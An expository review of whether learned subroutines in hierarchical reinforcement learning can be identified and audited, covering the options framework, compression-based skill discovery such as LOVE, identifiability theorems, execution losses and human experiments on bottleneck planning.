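# Whether reusable learned subroutines in hierarchical reinforcement learning can be identified and audited

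## What a learned subroutine is and what it would take to find and check one

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to act on more than one timescale. These agents use subroutines, which are stretches of behaviour, such as "go to the door", that an agent can start as a unit, run over several steps and reuse elsewhere. Much early work relied on subroutines that engineers wrote by hand, but in most later research the agent learns them. Nobody then has a written account of what each subroutine does or where it works, and it may be unclear whether the trained agent contains the subroutine its behaviour suggests.

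Identifying a proposed subroutine means showing that it is a real unit of the trained agent, not merely one convenient way of dividing up the agent's behaviour. Auditing a subroutine, once it has been identified, means checking it against a stated standard of what it should and should not do. Both require a fairly exact definition of a subroutine, and the usual one comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

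### States, rewards and policies

A reinforcement learning agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The agent is trained to find a policy with a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Bacon and Precup (2018), in *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning*, compare γ to an inflation rate. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy.

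A flat agent chooses a primitive action, such as moving one square, at every step. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), points out that primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy in a Markov decision process. This is the standard setting, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. So subroutines help with learning and planning but aren't necessary, and a well-trained agent could have none.

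### The options framework

Most of the field uses the definition in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which formalises a subroutine as an option with three parts. An initiation set lists the states where the agent may start the option. A policy picks the actions while the option runs. A termination condition gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. The agent follows the option's policy to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the agent recognises that the door is open. A primitive action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step.

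A high-level policy chooses which option to run. In the usual arrangement, known as call-and-return, the chosen option controls every action until it terminates, and then the high-level policy chooses again. Bacon and Precup liken this to a program calling a function, with a stack that keeps track of which function is running.

An agent's memory of which option it is running matters to anyone looking for options inside it. Sutton and colleagues observe that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting one down may prescribe different actions in the same intermediate state. The agent's next action therefore depends on both the state and which option is running, whereas a flat agent with an ordinary policy chooses its action from the state alone.

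For an option o that starts in state s and runs for k steps, the value equation is:

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ]

The terms r₁ to rₖ are the rewards collected while the option runs, s′ is the state where it stops, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. E is the average over chance outcomes, including how long the option takes. When k = 1, this is the ordinary equation for a single action. Sutton and colleagues also prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Standard planning and learning algorithms carry over to it.

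### A worked example in Four Rooms

Their test case is a grid of four rooms, now usually called Four Rooms, with single-cell hallways joining neighbouring rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, and an agent that would hit a wall stays put. Each room has two hallway options, eight in all, and each option takes the agent to one of the room's two hallways. The option can start at any cell in the room or in the other hallway. It stops as soon as the agent is outside the room, and hallway cells count as outside.

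Suppose every move succeeds, the discount is 0.9, a door lies five steps away, and a goal three steps beyond the door gives a reward of 1 on arrival. The value of standing in the doorway is 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step, after two steps of discounting. The door option collects no reward on the way to the door, so its value is 0.9⁵ × 0.81 ≈ 0.478. If the agent also has an option that covers the last three steps, it can reach the goal with two decisions instead of eight.

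A flat agent that walks the same eight squares also earns 0.9⁷, or 0.478. The option changed how often the agent had to decide, but not its path or return. An observer who sees only the path cannot tell which agent walked it, and in general the same behaviour can be divided into subroutines in many ways.

Hallway options speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues ran value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state, with the goal in one of the hallways. With primitive actions, correct values spread outward one cell per round, so most of the grid still had its starting value of zero after two rounds. Hallway options gave every state an accurate value in the same number of rounds. Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Hallway options alone could not reach it, because they only take the agent to a hallway. With both hallway options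 and primitive actions, the estimated values were close to correct in every state by the fourth round.

Classical semi-Markov theory treats such extended actions as indivisible. Sutton and colleagues instead described options as "no longer black boxes" but policies that one can examine and change. This is true of their eight hallway options, which they wrote themselves, but whether it is true of learned options is an open question.

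### Other forms of subroutine

Many learned subroutines are not represented as a list of triples. A goal-conditioned policy is a single network that receives a goal as an extra input, and each goal in effect selects a different subroutine. Feudal methods split the agent into a manager, which sets subgoals without specifying how to reach them, and a worker, which earns reward for reaching them.

In another family of methods, a code, usually written z, selects the subroutine, which these papers call a skill. Klissarov and colleagues describe how one well-known example, DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), is trained. The agent draws a code at random and acts on it, while a second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from the states the agent visits. The skill's reward in a state is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the true code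 and p is the probability of drawing that code. With eight equally likely codes, the reward is about 1.97 (in natural logarithms) if the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 90 per cent, and zero if it gives every code the same probability. This reward encourages skills that are easy to tell apart, whether or not they correspond to anything a person would name.

Recent work makes it even harder to say what counts as one subroutine. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, trained an agent for the dungeon game NetHack whose high-level policy mixes five reward functions, including rewards for exploring the map, eating and gaining experience. A low-level policy then acts to maximise the mixture. Each of the five weights has three permitted levels, which makes 243 settings (some redundant), and the high-level policy also picks a duration between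 1 and 128 steps. One could defensibly count five subroutines, 243, or a continuum that the settings sample coarsely.

In the extreme case, a learned subroutine may have no visible component at all. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the algorithm, not the architecture, makes a system hierarchical, and that a single undivided network can encode options implicitly in its weights. An auditor inspecting such a network will not find a separate part for each option.

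### What hierarchy is supposed to be good for

The same survey groups the claimed benefits for learning under exploration, credit assignment, transfer and planning. An agent that commits to "go to the door" covers more ground than one that chooses each step separately. When a reward arrives, the agent has fewer decisions to credit for it. A subroutine learned in one task may be useful in the next. A planner that predicts the outcomes of whole subroutines needs fewer predictions to look equally far ahead, so its errors accumulate less. Klissarov and colleagues also warn that a decomposition that fits the problem badly can slow learning or rule out the best policy, and that discovering a decomposition can take more work than solving the task without one.

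Experiments on how much of this happens in practice also bear on identification. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, an early attempt to separate the benefits of hierarchy, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through mazes and pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress. They then trained a flat "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. With rewards summed over three steps, the shadow agent performed competitively on every task except the plain maze. They concluded that most of the advantage lay in exploration, and simpler exploration tricks gave flat agents comparable results.

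Newer evidence is more favourable to hierarchy in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore, so better exploration cannot explain the gains. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four standard flat methods on up to one billion recorded transitions of simulated robot behaviour. The methods levelled off well short of full success, and all four failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. Larger networks helped only a little, while shortening the horizon helped a great deal. SHARSA, a two-level method that shortens the horizon both for estimating values and for choosing actions, was the only method with non-trivial results on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. Some of the gain did not require subroutines, since on many tasks a flat policy improved substantially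 when its values were estimated over several steps at a time.

For agents that do collect their own experience, Matthews and colleagues reach a conclusion close to the 2019 finding. Their NetHack agent learned more slowly than competing methods at first, overtook them at around 5 billion steps, and finished ahead after 40 billion. Changing the high-level policy's discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, had little effect, so they attribute the gain to better exploration rather than long-term reasoning. They also write that flat methods remain "overwhelmingly the tool of choice" in online settings.

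The shadow agent had no built-in subroutines, yet it performed about as well as its hierarchical teacher on three of four tasks. Strong performance on a long task is therefore poor evidence that an agent contains subroutines, and a hierarchy that helped with exploration during training may contribute much less to the finished agent.

### Readability, and its limits

Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability as a benefit of hierarchy, alongside its benefits for learning. A person would find the forces at a robot's joints hard to interpret, but could easily follow a sequence like "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor" and correct the robot at that level. They suggest hierarchy could serve as an interface for keeping powerful agents aligned with human intentions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes hierarchical policies among the methods for explaining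 what an agent's policy does.

Klissarov and colleagues caution in their survey that "not all HRL algorithms produce interpretable behaviour" (HRL being hierarchical reinforcement learning). Their summary table rates fifteen families of methods on credit assignment, exploration and transfer, but not on interpretability. Luo writes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, that abstract representations are "sometimes" easier for people to understand, and that too much abstraction is also dangerous.

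The stairs example is readable because each phrase describes what the robot goes on to do. If a designer has labeled code number 4 "reach the stairs", and that code usually takes the robot there but sometimes does something else, the trace is readable but misleading. Deciding whether to trust the label requires examining the subroutine behind it.

### Four tests for identification

The definition of an option, together with the idea of reuse, suggests four working tests for a proposed subroutine.

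*It has a start and an end.* An observer should be able to say where the unit begins and why it stops. The hallway options pass this test. Many learned subroutines stop only because they reach a time limit. DIAYN-style skills usually run for a fixed number of steps, as did the subroutines in the 2019 robot experiments. Such a limit is a real boundary, but it comes from the training set-up and doesn't show what the agent has learned. The test also rules out options that always stop after one step, which are primitive actions, and options that run for the whole episode, which are flat policies. Both occur in practice with option-critic, a method that learns options directly from the task reward. Interruption also makes an option's end harder to identify. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent does at least as well if it abandons an option whenever switching has the higher value, so an agent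 built this way will often stop an option before its termination condition is met.

A learned subroutine should recur across tasks, since reuse is much of the reason to have subroutines. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "skill" only for options that describe local and reusable behaviour. An option for going to a door, for example, should be used again when the goal moves to another spot beyond the same door. Klissarov and colleagues note that most skills trained to be distinguishable by the states they reach stay bound to those states and do not transfer to similar but unfamiliar places. Testing for recurrence can also produce false positives. Any agent that leaves a room uses the door, so a flat agent's paths will share a stretch that ends at the doorway whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to "go to the door".

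*Changing it changes behaviour as predicted.* Suppose an experimenter alters the east-door option so that it heads for the south door. Every route that calls the option should change, in every task, and routes that never call it should stay the same. The experimenter has to make a specific prediction before the edit, because damage almost anywhere in a network changes behaviour somehow. This is the test that can distinguish a unit inside the agent from a pattern in behaviour that comes from the building's layout. The test is simple when each option has its own policy. When one network implements every skill, editing the shared weights alters all of them, so the experimenter has to change the code or the network's internal activity instead.

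*Rival ways of dividing the behaviour do worse.* The eight-step walk to the goal can be divided into five steps and three, four and four, or eight single moves. All three accounts fit the walk and give 0.478. Choosing between them requires a measure on which they differ, such as how well each predicts the agent's moves in a new task, or how concisely each can describe a large body of behaviour when the length includes the subroutines themselves. If the goal moves, the five-step stretch to the door should stay intact, but a four-step stretch ending in the middle of the floor should not. The comparison should also include the flat agent, because otherwise some set of subroutines is guaranteed to win.

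None of the four tests is enough alone. A system with an explicit list of options passes the start-and-end test almost by construction, but it can still fail the others if the high-level policy uses only a few of those options. The intervention test seems the hardest to pass by accident.

### What an audit adds

A subroutine can pass all four tests and still be a bad subroutine. Suppose the agent has a unit that starts anywhere in the room, recurs in every task, responds to intervention and beats its rivals, but takes the agent to the wrong door one time in ten. The unit has been successfully identified, but whether that error rate is acceptable depends on a standard that must come from outside the agent.

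Klissarov and colleagues point to Hoare logic, a 1969 system for reasoning about whether computer programs are correct, as a model for such a standard. It describes a piece of code by a pre-condition that must hold before it runs and a post-condition that must hold afterwards. An option's initiation set matches the pre-condition, its policy matches the code, and its termination condition matches the post-condition, which makes the option a convenient unit to audit. In Hoare logic, however, a person states the conditions and then checks the program against them. A learned initiation set or termination condition is part of what is being tested, so an option that has learned to stop at the wrong door still satisfies its own termination condition.

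The learned conditions can be wrong in other ways. Many methods let every option start in every state, which amounts to having no pre-condition. Klissarov and colleagues describe a problem that can arise in methods that do learn where an option works. The option fails from some state early in training, so the agent stops trying it there, and the option never receives the training that would have made it succeed. The learned initiation set then reflects the history of training as much as it reflects where the option could work.

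The auditor has to specify where the subroutine may start, where it must end, and how reliably it must get there. Even in Four Rooms, reliability needs a number, because moves succeed only two times in three. An agent five steps from a door in a straight line gets there in exactly five moves with probability (2/3)⁵, about 13 per cent, however good its policy, so "reaches the door in five steps" would fail a perfect option. A testable specification would be "reaches the east door within 30 steps in 95 per cent of runs, from any cell in the room, without entering the other hallway", and someone has to decide that 95 is the right figure.

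If an option passes the check, the result applies only when the option starts in a state the specification allows. The high-level policy decides when to start it, and Bacon and Precup warn that an agent may not be optimal even if each of its options is optimal for its own subgoal.

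## Theory: why behaviour alone does not settle where the subroutines are

A single eight-step walk is little evidence, but even a large collection of walks often doesn't show where an agent's subroutines begin and end. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is so for a popular way of learning skills from recorded behaviour.

Methods of this kind fit a statistical model with hidden variables to a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. At each step, one hidden variable marks whether a new skill begins, and another labels the skill that is running. Each skill's policy assigns a probability to the recorded action. Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded actions under the model.

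Many different sets of skills reach the same maximum likelihood. One skill per trajectory reproduces the data perfectly, because each skill replays its own trajectory. One skill per time step does so too, and amounts to the original primitive actions. Neither is much use in a new task, but both have the same likelihood as a useful division. Jiang and colleagues call this the underspecification problem.

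### Charging for the sequence of skills

Their remedy, a method called LOVE, adds a second quantity to the training objective: the description length of the skill sequence. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit a trajectory to a receiver who already has the skills. The sender only needs to name each skill as it starts, since the skill's policy and termination condition supply the rest. The best code spends −log₂ p(z) bits on a skill that makes up a share p(z) of all calls, so common skills get short names. The average cost of a trajectory is then

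n_s × H(z)

where n_s is the average number of skills per trajectory and H(z) is the entropy of the skills, which is the average number of bits needed to name one. LOVE minimises this product subject to a constraint on the likelihood, so that it can't save bits by reproducing the data badly.

The product of n_s and H(z) penalises one-step skills, because they make n_s large. It does not penalise using a separate skill for every trajectory, even though this makes H(z) large, as a small example shows. Let segment A be the moves up, up, right, right, and let segment B be down, down, left, left. Suppose the data consist of four equally common trajectories: AA, AB, BA and BB.

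With one skill per segment, encoding a trajectory takes two calls at 1 bit each, or 2 bits. With one skill per whole trajectory, it takes a single call that selects one of four skills, which is also 2 bits. Encoding each move separately takes 8 × 2 = 16 bits. The reusable segments and the replayed trajectories therefore need the same number of bits. They differ only in what the receiver has to store beforehand, which is 8 moves for the two segments and 32 for the four trajectories, and LOVE's formula does not count this storage.

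### Why the tie is general

Suppose every trajectory consists of n segments, Z₁ to Zₙ. Then

H(Z₁, …, Zₙ) ≤ H(Z₁) + … + H(Zₙ) ≤ n × H(z)

The left-hand side is the average number of bits needed to encode a trajectory with one skill per whole trajectory, and the right-hand side is the number needed with one skill per segment. The first inequality is the subadditivity of entropy, which means that encoding several things together never takes more bits than encoding them separately. The second holds because the segment skills share one code across all positions in the trajectory. Reusable segments therefore never need fewer bits than whole trajectories, and they need the same number only when the segments are independent and each is equally common at every position. If AA and BB each make up 30 per cent of the data and AB and BA each make up 20 per cent, the segments need 2 bits and whole trajectories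 need 1.97.

The argument holds only if every trajectory has the same number of segments. If the data were A and AA in equal shares, a single skill A would take 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for two whole-trajectory skills, but only because the formula leaves out the bits needed to signal when a trajectory ends. The datasets that Jiang and colleagues used to score LOVE's boundaries have a fixed number of segments per trajectory.

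The principle of minimum description length, which Jiang and colleagues draw on, adds the length of the message to the length of the model needed to decode it. They acknowledge that they minimise only the length of the message. To keep the model simple, they rely on implicit regularisation, the tendency of neural network training to end up with simple functions. This may well have helped, but none of their experiments isolates its effect.

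Limiting the number of skills can rule out some of the tied segmentations. LOVE's model had ten skill labels in the main experiments. That limit wouldn't break the tie between segments A and B and the four whole trajectories, which need only four labels. It does rule out one alternative in the simplest test dataset, Simple Colors, where each sequence strings together six patterns drawn independently from a set of three. The optimal cost with one label per pattern is 6.32 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Using one label per whole sequence would cost the same, but would require 3⁶ = 729 labels to cover every possible sequence. Using one label for each ordered pair of patterns also costs 6.32 nats, and requires only nine labels. When LOVE settled on single patterns, something outside its stated objective must have led it to choose them over pairs.

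The formula has another degenerate minimum. A LOVE skill is a policy that reacts to the state, so if the state alone determined the right action everywhere, one skill running from start to finish would reproduce all the data using zero bits. That skill would be a flat policy. In LOVE's main experiment, the agent had to collect objects in a given order, but the demonstrations left out the instruction naming the next object, so the skill labels had to supply it. Had the demonstrations included the instruction, a capable enough network could have explained them with a single skill.

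### What LOVE recovered

LOVE found sensible boundaries in these experiments. On Simple Colors, Jiang and colleagues compared it with VTA, which only maximises likelihood. Both methods reproduced the sequences about equally well, but LOVE's boundaries had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, maximum 1) of 0.91, against 0.82 for VTA. LOVE's code length was also shorter, at 6.34 nats against 7.58.

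The main experiment used 2,000 demonstrations of an agent collecting three objects in a 10 × 10 grid with walls. The researchers considered the natural division to be one segment per object, covering the walk to it and the pick-up. LOVE scored 0.92 against this standard. VTA and DDO, another likelihood-based method, both scored 0.32 because they had learned skills that lasted a single action. Forcing their skills to last at least three steps raised the scores only to 0.36 and 0.35. LOVE used the same minimum length in training, because single-action skills formed local optima that it had trouble escaping.

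Two further comparisons suggest that the limit on labels mattered. A penalty on the number of skill calls alone scored 0.86, not far below LOVE, while a penalty on entropy alone scored 0.35. Without a limit on labels, giving every trajectory its own skill minimises the number of calls, so the first penalty should have failed badly. When Jiang and colleagues varied the limit, LOVE scored 0.35 with two labels, 0.92 with ten and 0.94 with fifty. But three objects drawn from ten types can come in 720 orders, so even fifty labels are probably too few for whole-trajectory skills, and the test did not reach the range where the tie would matter.

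The learned skills were useful on new tasks that required five objects and gave a reward only at the end. LOVE's best average return on these tasks was 0.7 out of 1, and the other methods compared got zero. But the skills were harder to name than one would expect from their boundary scores. Each skill went to an object and picked it up, but the skills correlated little with the type of object. Skill 1 mostly fetched whatever lay above the agent. In one example task that was a diamond, and an auditor who labelled the skill "fetch the diamond" from that task would have been wrong.

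Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, report that on longer, harder tasks LOVE's objective may still give a degenerate solution that marks an entire trajectory as one skill. Their method first uses a large language model to cut each trajectory into pieces of one to five actions and afterwards only merges pieces, so the language model proposed every final boundary. They argue that complex tasks need such prior knowledge in addition to an information-theoretic objective, and so concede that the recorded behaviour was not enough.

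### Paying for the library as well

Storage is easier to count when skills are pieces of text. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a web agent that keeps a skill library and tidies it every second round of training. It minimises the total length of all the skills plus, for each successful trajectory, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it using those skills. The tidying step turns action sequences that recur in several skills into new skills and removes skills that no recent trajectory has used.

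Applied to the A and B example, with one unit for every stored move and every call, this rule breaks the tie:

| Cost | Two segment skills | Four whole-trajectory skills | Single moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE's message, bits per trajectory | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Library plus programs, each trajectory recorded once | 16 | 36 | 32 |
| Library plus programs, each trajectory recorded seven times | 64 | 60 | 224 |

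The segments are the better choice when each trajectory occurs once. With seven copies of each, the whole trajectories are better, because the library counts only once towards the total while every call adds to it. A nested library, in which four long skills call A and B, is better still, at 44. The two cases contain the same movements and differ only in how often they occur.

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) uses description length during training as a reward signal on each successful trajectory. An agent trained this way should produce behaviour that compresses well into skills. Good compression is then weaker evidence about how the agent works inside, because training rewarded it directly.

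### The best hierarchy for a set of tasks

Well before LOVE, *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) proposed a criterion that penalises the subroutines too. It starts from a set of tasks and the optimal behaviour in each. A candidate hierarchy is a set of options, and an agent using it has a separate top-level policy for each task and option policies that all tasks share. The hierarchy's model evidence is the fraction of all possible combinations of these policies that produce the optimal behaviour, and the best hierarchy has the highest evidence.

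The calculation counts the choices an agent must get right. Suppose an agent has four moves at every cell and two door options. A top-level decision then has six possible values, and a decision inside an option has four. Consider tasks that share a five-step route to a door and then continue for three steps to different goals. A flat agent needs eight correct decisions per task at log₂ 4 = 2 bits each, or 16 bits. An agent with door options needs four top-level decisions per task (one call to the option and three moves) at log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits each, or 10.3 bits. The five decisions inside the option add another 10 bits. For one task, the agent with options therefore needs more bits than the flat agent, 20.3 against 16. But the option's policy is counted only once however many tasks use it, so for ten tasks the totals are about 113 bits with the option and 160 without.

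Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the highest model evidence also gives the shortest code for the target behaviour and minimises the geometric mean number of trial-and-error attempts an agent needs to discover the best policy.

They simulated agents in a grid of rooms to show why the choice of subroutines matters. Compared with a flat agent, an agent with subroutines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path to a goal much faster, while one with subroutines for walking into corners learned much more slowly. They also scored four ways of dividing the grid, including the four rooms and the undivided grid, and the expected number of attempts ranged from 685 to 65,947.

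The corner agent is a useful test case for identification because its corner subroutines have clear starts and ends and are real parts of the agent, put there by the experimenters. A search for the best hierarchy would return the doorways and miss these subroutines, because model evidence measures which subroutines an agent ought to have, given its tasks. The next section covers four experiments that tested whether people find the best hierarchy.

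The answer also depends on the tasks and on some arbitrary details. The tasks here were all the shortest-path problems in the grid. If every goal had been in a corner, the corner subroutines would presumably have looked much better. In one layout, two clusters of locations met at a middle location that could belong to either cluster with equal evidence. In the rooms grid, the best division sometimes gained an extra one-cell region near the middle of a room, depending on which of several equally short paths the researchers had put in the data. They avoided this by selecting a set of paths whose traffic matched the typical traffic across all shortest paths.

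### When subroutines have little to offer

In some environments no set of subroutines helps much. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) analyses deterministic tasks that give a reward only at the goal. It measures the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution. With four moves and eight-step solutions, the difficulty is 4 × 8 = 32. Adding four skills that halve the solution length gives 8 × 4, which is also 32, so by this measure the skills do not make the task easier to learn.

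Skills can shorten solutions more when the solutions are more compressible. Li and colleagues define incompressibility as, roughly, the number of bits needed to encode the solutions with the best possible code, divided by the number needed to write them out as primitive actions. They prove that skills can reduce learning difficulty less when incompressibility is higher. They also prove that some environments are so incompressible that every possible set of macroactions, which are fixed action sequences that ignore the state, makes learning from experience harder. Skills can still improve exploration in these environments, which fits earlier findings by Nachum and colleagues and by Matthews and colleagues that hierarchy mainly helps agents explore.

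They then trained agents with options discovered by LOVE and measured how many environment steps the agents needed, as a fraction of the number needed without options:

| Environment | Incompressibility | Steps needed, relative to no options |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking (a small grid with one start and one goal) | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE2 (collecting two objects in order) | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
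| 8Puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The trend is clear for four environments with five runs each, but the two puzzle results have standard errors of nearly 0.2. Li and colleagues also set the ratio to 1 whenever options failed to help, so the table cannot show whether options did harm.

In CliffWalking, LEMMA, another compression-based method, found a single macroaction, which was the entire shortest path from start to goal. A skill that covers the whole trajectory counts as degenerate in LOVE's setting, but it is optimal here because there is only one task to solve. On the Rubik's cube, LEMMA found no macroactions. A decomposition is best only relative to a set of tasks and a cost, so anyone who relies on a compression score to report an agent's "true" subroutines has to state both.

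### How the agent runs its options

Even a fixed set of options does not determine behaviour. In call-and-return execution, an agent keeps running an option until it ends, even if a chance event has made another option more valuable. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the resulting loss into execution loss, which comes from committing to options when the agent is deployed, and policy loss, which comes from having trained the high-level policy on the assumption that the agent would commit.

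In their exact example, an agent in a grid world loses 1 point per step. An agent that trains and acts with commitment scores −12 on average. If the same agent chooses again at every step, it scores −11, so the execution loss is 1. Training the high-level policy for step-by-step choice raises the score to −8, so the policy loss is 3. If the agent has to commit while using that retrained policy, it scores −14, the lowest of the four results. Liu and Jing prove that the same ordering holds in any two-level hierarchy. In deeper hierarchies, choosing again from above can lower the score, because lower levels may optimise different rewards from the levels above them.

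They found similar effects with learned options in a version of Four Rooms that replaced about one move in three with a step to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell. Agents with eight options took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal when they committed to each option, and 23.4 when they chose again at every step. Agents trained to choose at every step took 16.8.

LOVE's difficulty was that different subroutines can produce the same behaviour. Here the same options produce four different returns.

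### What identifiability theorems assume

In statistics, a model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parts, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. Several recent theorems establish identifiability for similar problems, but they rely on assumptions that recorded behaviour alone does not guarantee.

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method related to DIAYN recovers the true features of the environment's state up to a linear transformation, provided the skills are sufficiently diverse. The algorithm draws the skill codes itself, so there are no hidden skills to discover, and the theorem does not cover boundaries between skills. The theorem also assumes that every change of state identifies exactly one skill, which is false when two skills share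 a step.

A second group of results deals with hidden actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) analyses a method that infers actions from video, and offers an explanation for why discrete action codes work well in practice. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, considers recordings that show what happened but not which action caused it. With one demonstrator, the recordings give only a single mixture of the actions' effects, which can be separated in many ways. Schur proves that if several demonstrators share an environment but differ enough in how often they take each action, the data determine both the actions and the demonstrators' policies, up to relabelling. These actions last only one step, but varied demonstrators play much the same role as varied tasks.

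*End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies the closest formal match to options, a system that switches between hidden regimes, each with its own dynamics, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The regimes resemble options, and the switching rule resembles a termination condition combined with a high-level policy. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the data determine the number of regimes, their dynamics and the switching probabilities, up to relabelling. One condition is that the switching probabilities are analytic functions of the state, which rules out sudden jumps. The hallway options in Four Rooms would violate this condition even in a continuous version of the grid, because their probability of stopping jumps from 0 to 1 at the door. The theorem also assumes that regimes produced the data.

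Two other papers make comparable assumptions about subtasks. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, define subtasks as the smallest set of options that accounts for the data without any option following two different policies in the same state. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a model to predict the next action and places a boundary where the model's error jumps. The paper's theorem shows that prediction gets worse when the agent changes skill, provided the agent acts consistently and confidently within a skill and deviates at a switch.

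Both approaches would give the expected answer for the A and B trajectories. Two options are enough to explain every branch, and only the moves that begin a segment are unpredictable. But a flat agent can produce the same four trajectories in the same proportions without any memory of which segment is running. It chooses up or down with equal probability at the start and at the two cells where a first segment can end, and it follows a fixed rule at every other cell. No number of further recordings will distinguish this agent from one that calls A and B, but editing the agents would. Editing the hierarchical agent's option A should change both halves of AA, whereas editing the flat agent's rule at one cell in the first half leaves its rule for the second half unchanged.

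## Experiments on people and animals

Psychologists have long looked for subroutines without being able to list the parts of the system they study. They can set new tasks, time the answers and, in animals, switch groups of brain cells on or off, but they cannot edit, for example, a person's policy for reaching a door.

### Why psychologists expect nested units

Actions fit inside subtasks, which fit inside longer activities. Solway and colleagues give the example of turning on the stove, which is part of boiling water, which is part of cooking pasta. This observation goes back to the earliest days of psychology. The opposing view treated behaviour as a flat set of associations between stimuli and responses. In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) trace the nested view to William James, who thought that people deliberate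 only now and then, mostly to choose and start habitual sequences of actions. Edward Tolman later described purposive action as a hierarchy of goals, and research on planning in artificial intelligence revived the idea in the 1970s.

Animal behaviour also looks hierarchical. A mouse sniffs or moves a whisker in a fraction of a second, combines these movements into bouts of exploration that last several seconds, and repeats those bouts for minutes while it forages. Mazzucato (2022), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, calls this nesting a leading theory of how behaviour is organised in time. He adds that what counts as a single action depends on the resolution of the analysis and on the scientific question. An observer therefore can't use nested timescales to determine where one unit stops and the next begins.

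Another reason to suspect that people plan in options is that doing so would reduce errors. Botvinick and Weinstein simulated agents that planned a route through Four Rooms, with a 10 per cent chance of losing their place at each imagined step. At that rate, an agent gets through an eight-move plan without a slip 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸) and through a plan of two options 81 per cent of the time (0.9²). To plan in options without simulating each move, the agent needs predictions of how each option is likely to end, how long it takes and how much reward it brings. People have limited working memory, so they would gain a lot from planning this way, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

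### Towns with a bottleneck

Solway and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people find the hierarchy that is best by their criterion, described in the previous section. In the first, forty people learned a virtual town of ten locations by memorising which were next to which, without ever seeing a map. The town had two halves joined by a single link, and every location had exactly three neighbours, so none stood out by its number of neighbours. Participants then chose a site for a bus stop, which they could jump to from anywhere during later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, the two locations at the ends of the link were the first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

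Participants had clearly worked out the town's layout from local information. But a flat planner with a good map would put the bus stop in the same place, and Solway and colleagues concede that the question may have made participants think in an unusual way.

The next two experiments dropped the bus stop and used a town of nineteen locations, in which a single location, the bottleneck, connected the two sides. Participants could look at a map this time, because the experiments tested how they used the bottleneck, not whether they could discover it. Ten people saw a start and a goal and had to name any one location on the shortest path. They strongly tended to name the bottleneck. When they had to mark the whole path in any order, they tended to mark the bottleneck first. This looks like top-down planning, although the bottleneck is also the safest answer for someone who has planned nothing,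 since every route between the two sides goes through it.

Response times avoid part of that problem. Twenty-one people saw a start, a destination and a third location, C, and had to say whether their route would pass through C. The right answer was yes on trials where the trip crossed the town and C was either the bottleneck or a location next to it, and no on trials where the trip stayed on one side. Participants got 98 per cent of the questions right, and their correct answers were faster when C was the bottleneck. Differences in how often each location came up did not explain the effect.

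A person who first decides which side of town to be on and later chooses the streets would produce these times, and so would a person who has only noticed that cross-town trips use the bottleneck and local trips don't. Both divide the town into two regions, but only the first needs anything like a subroutine for getting to the crossing.

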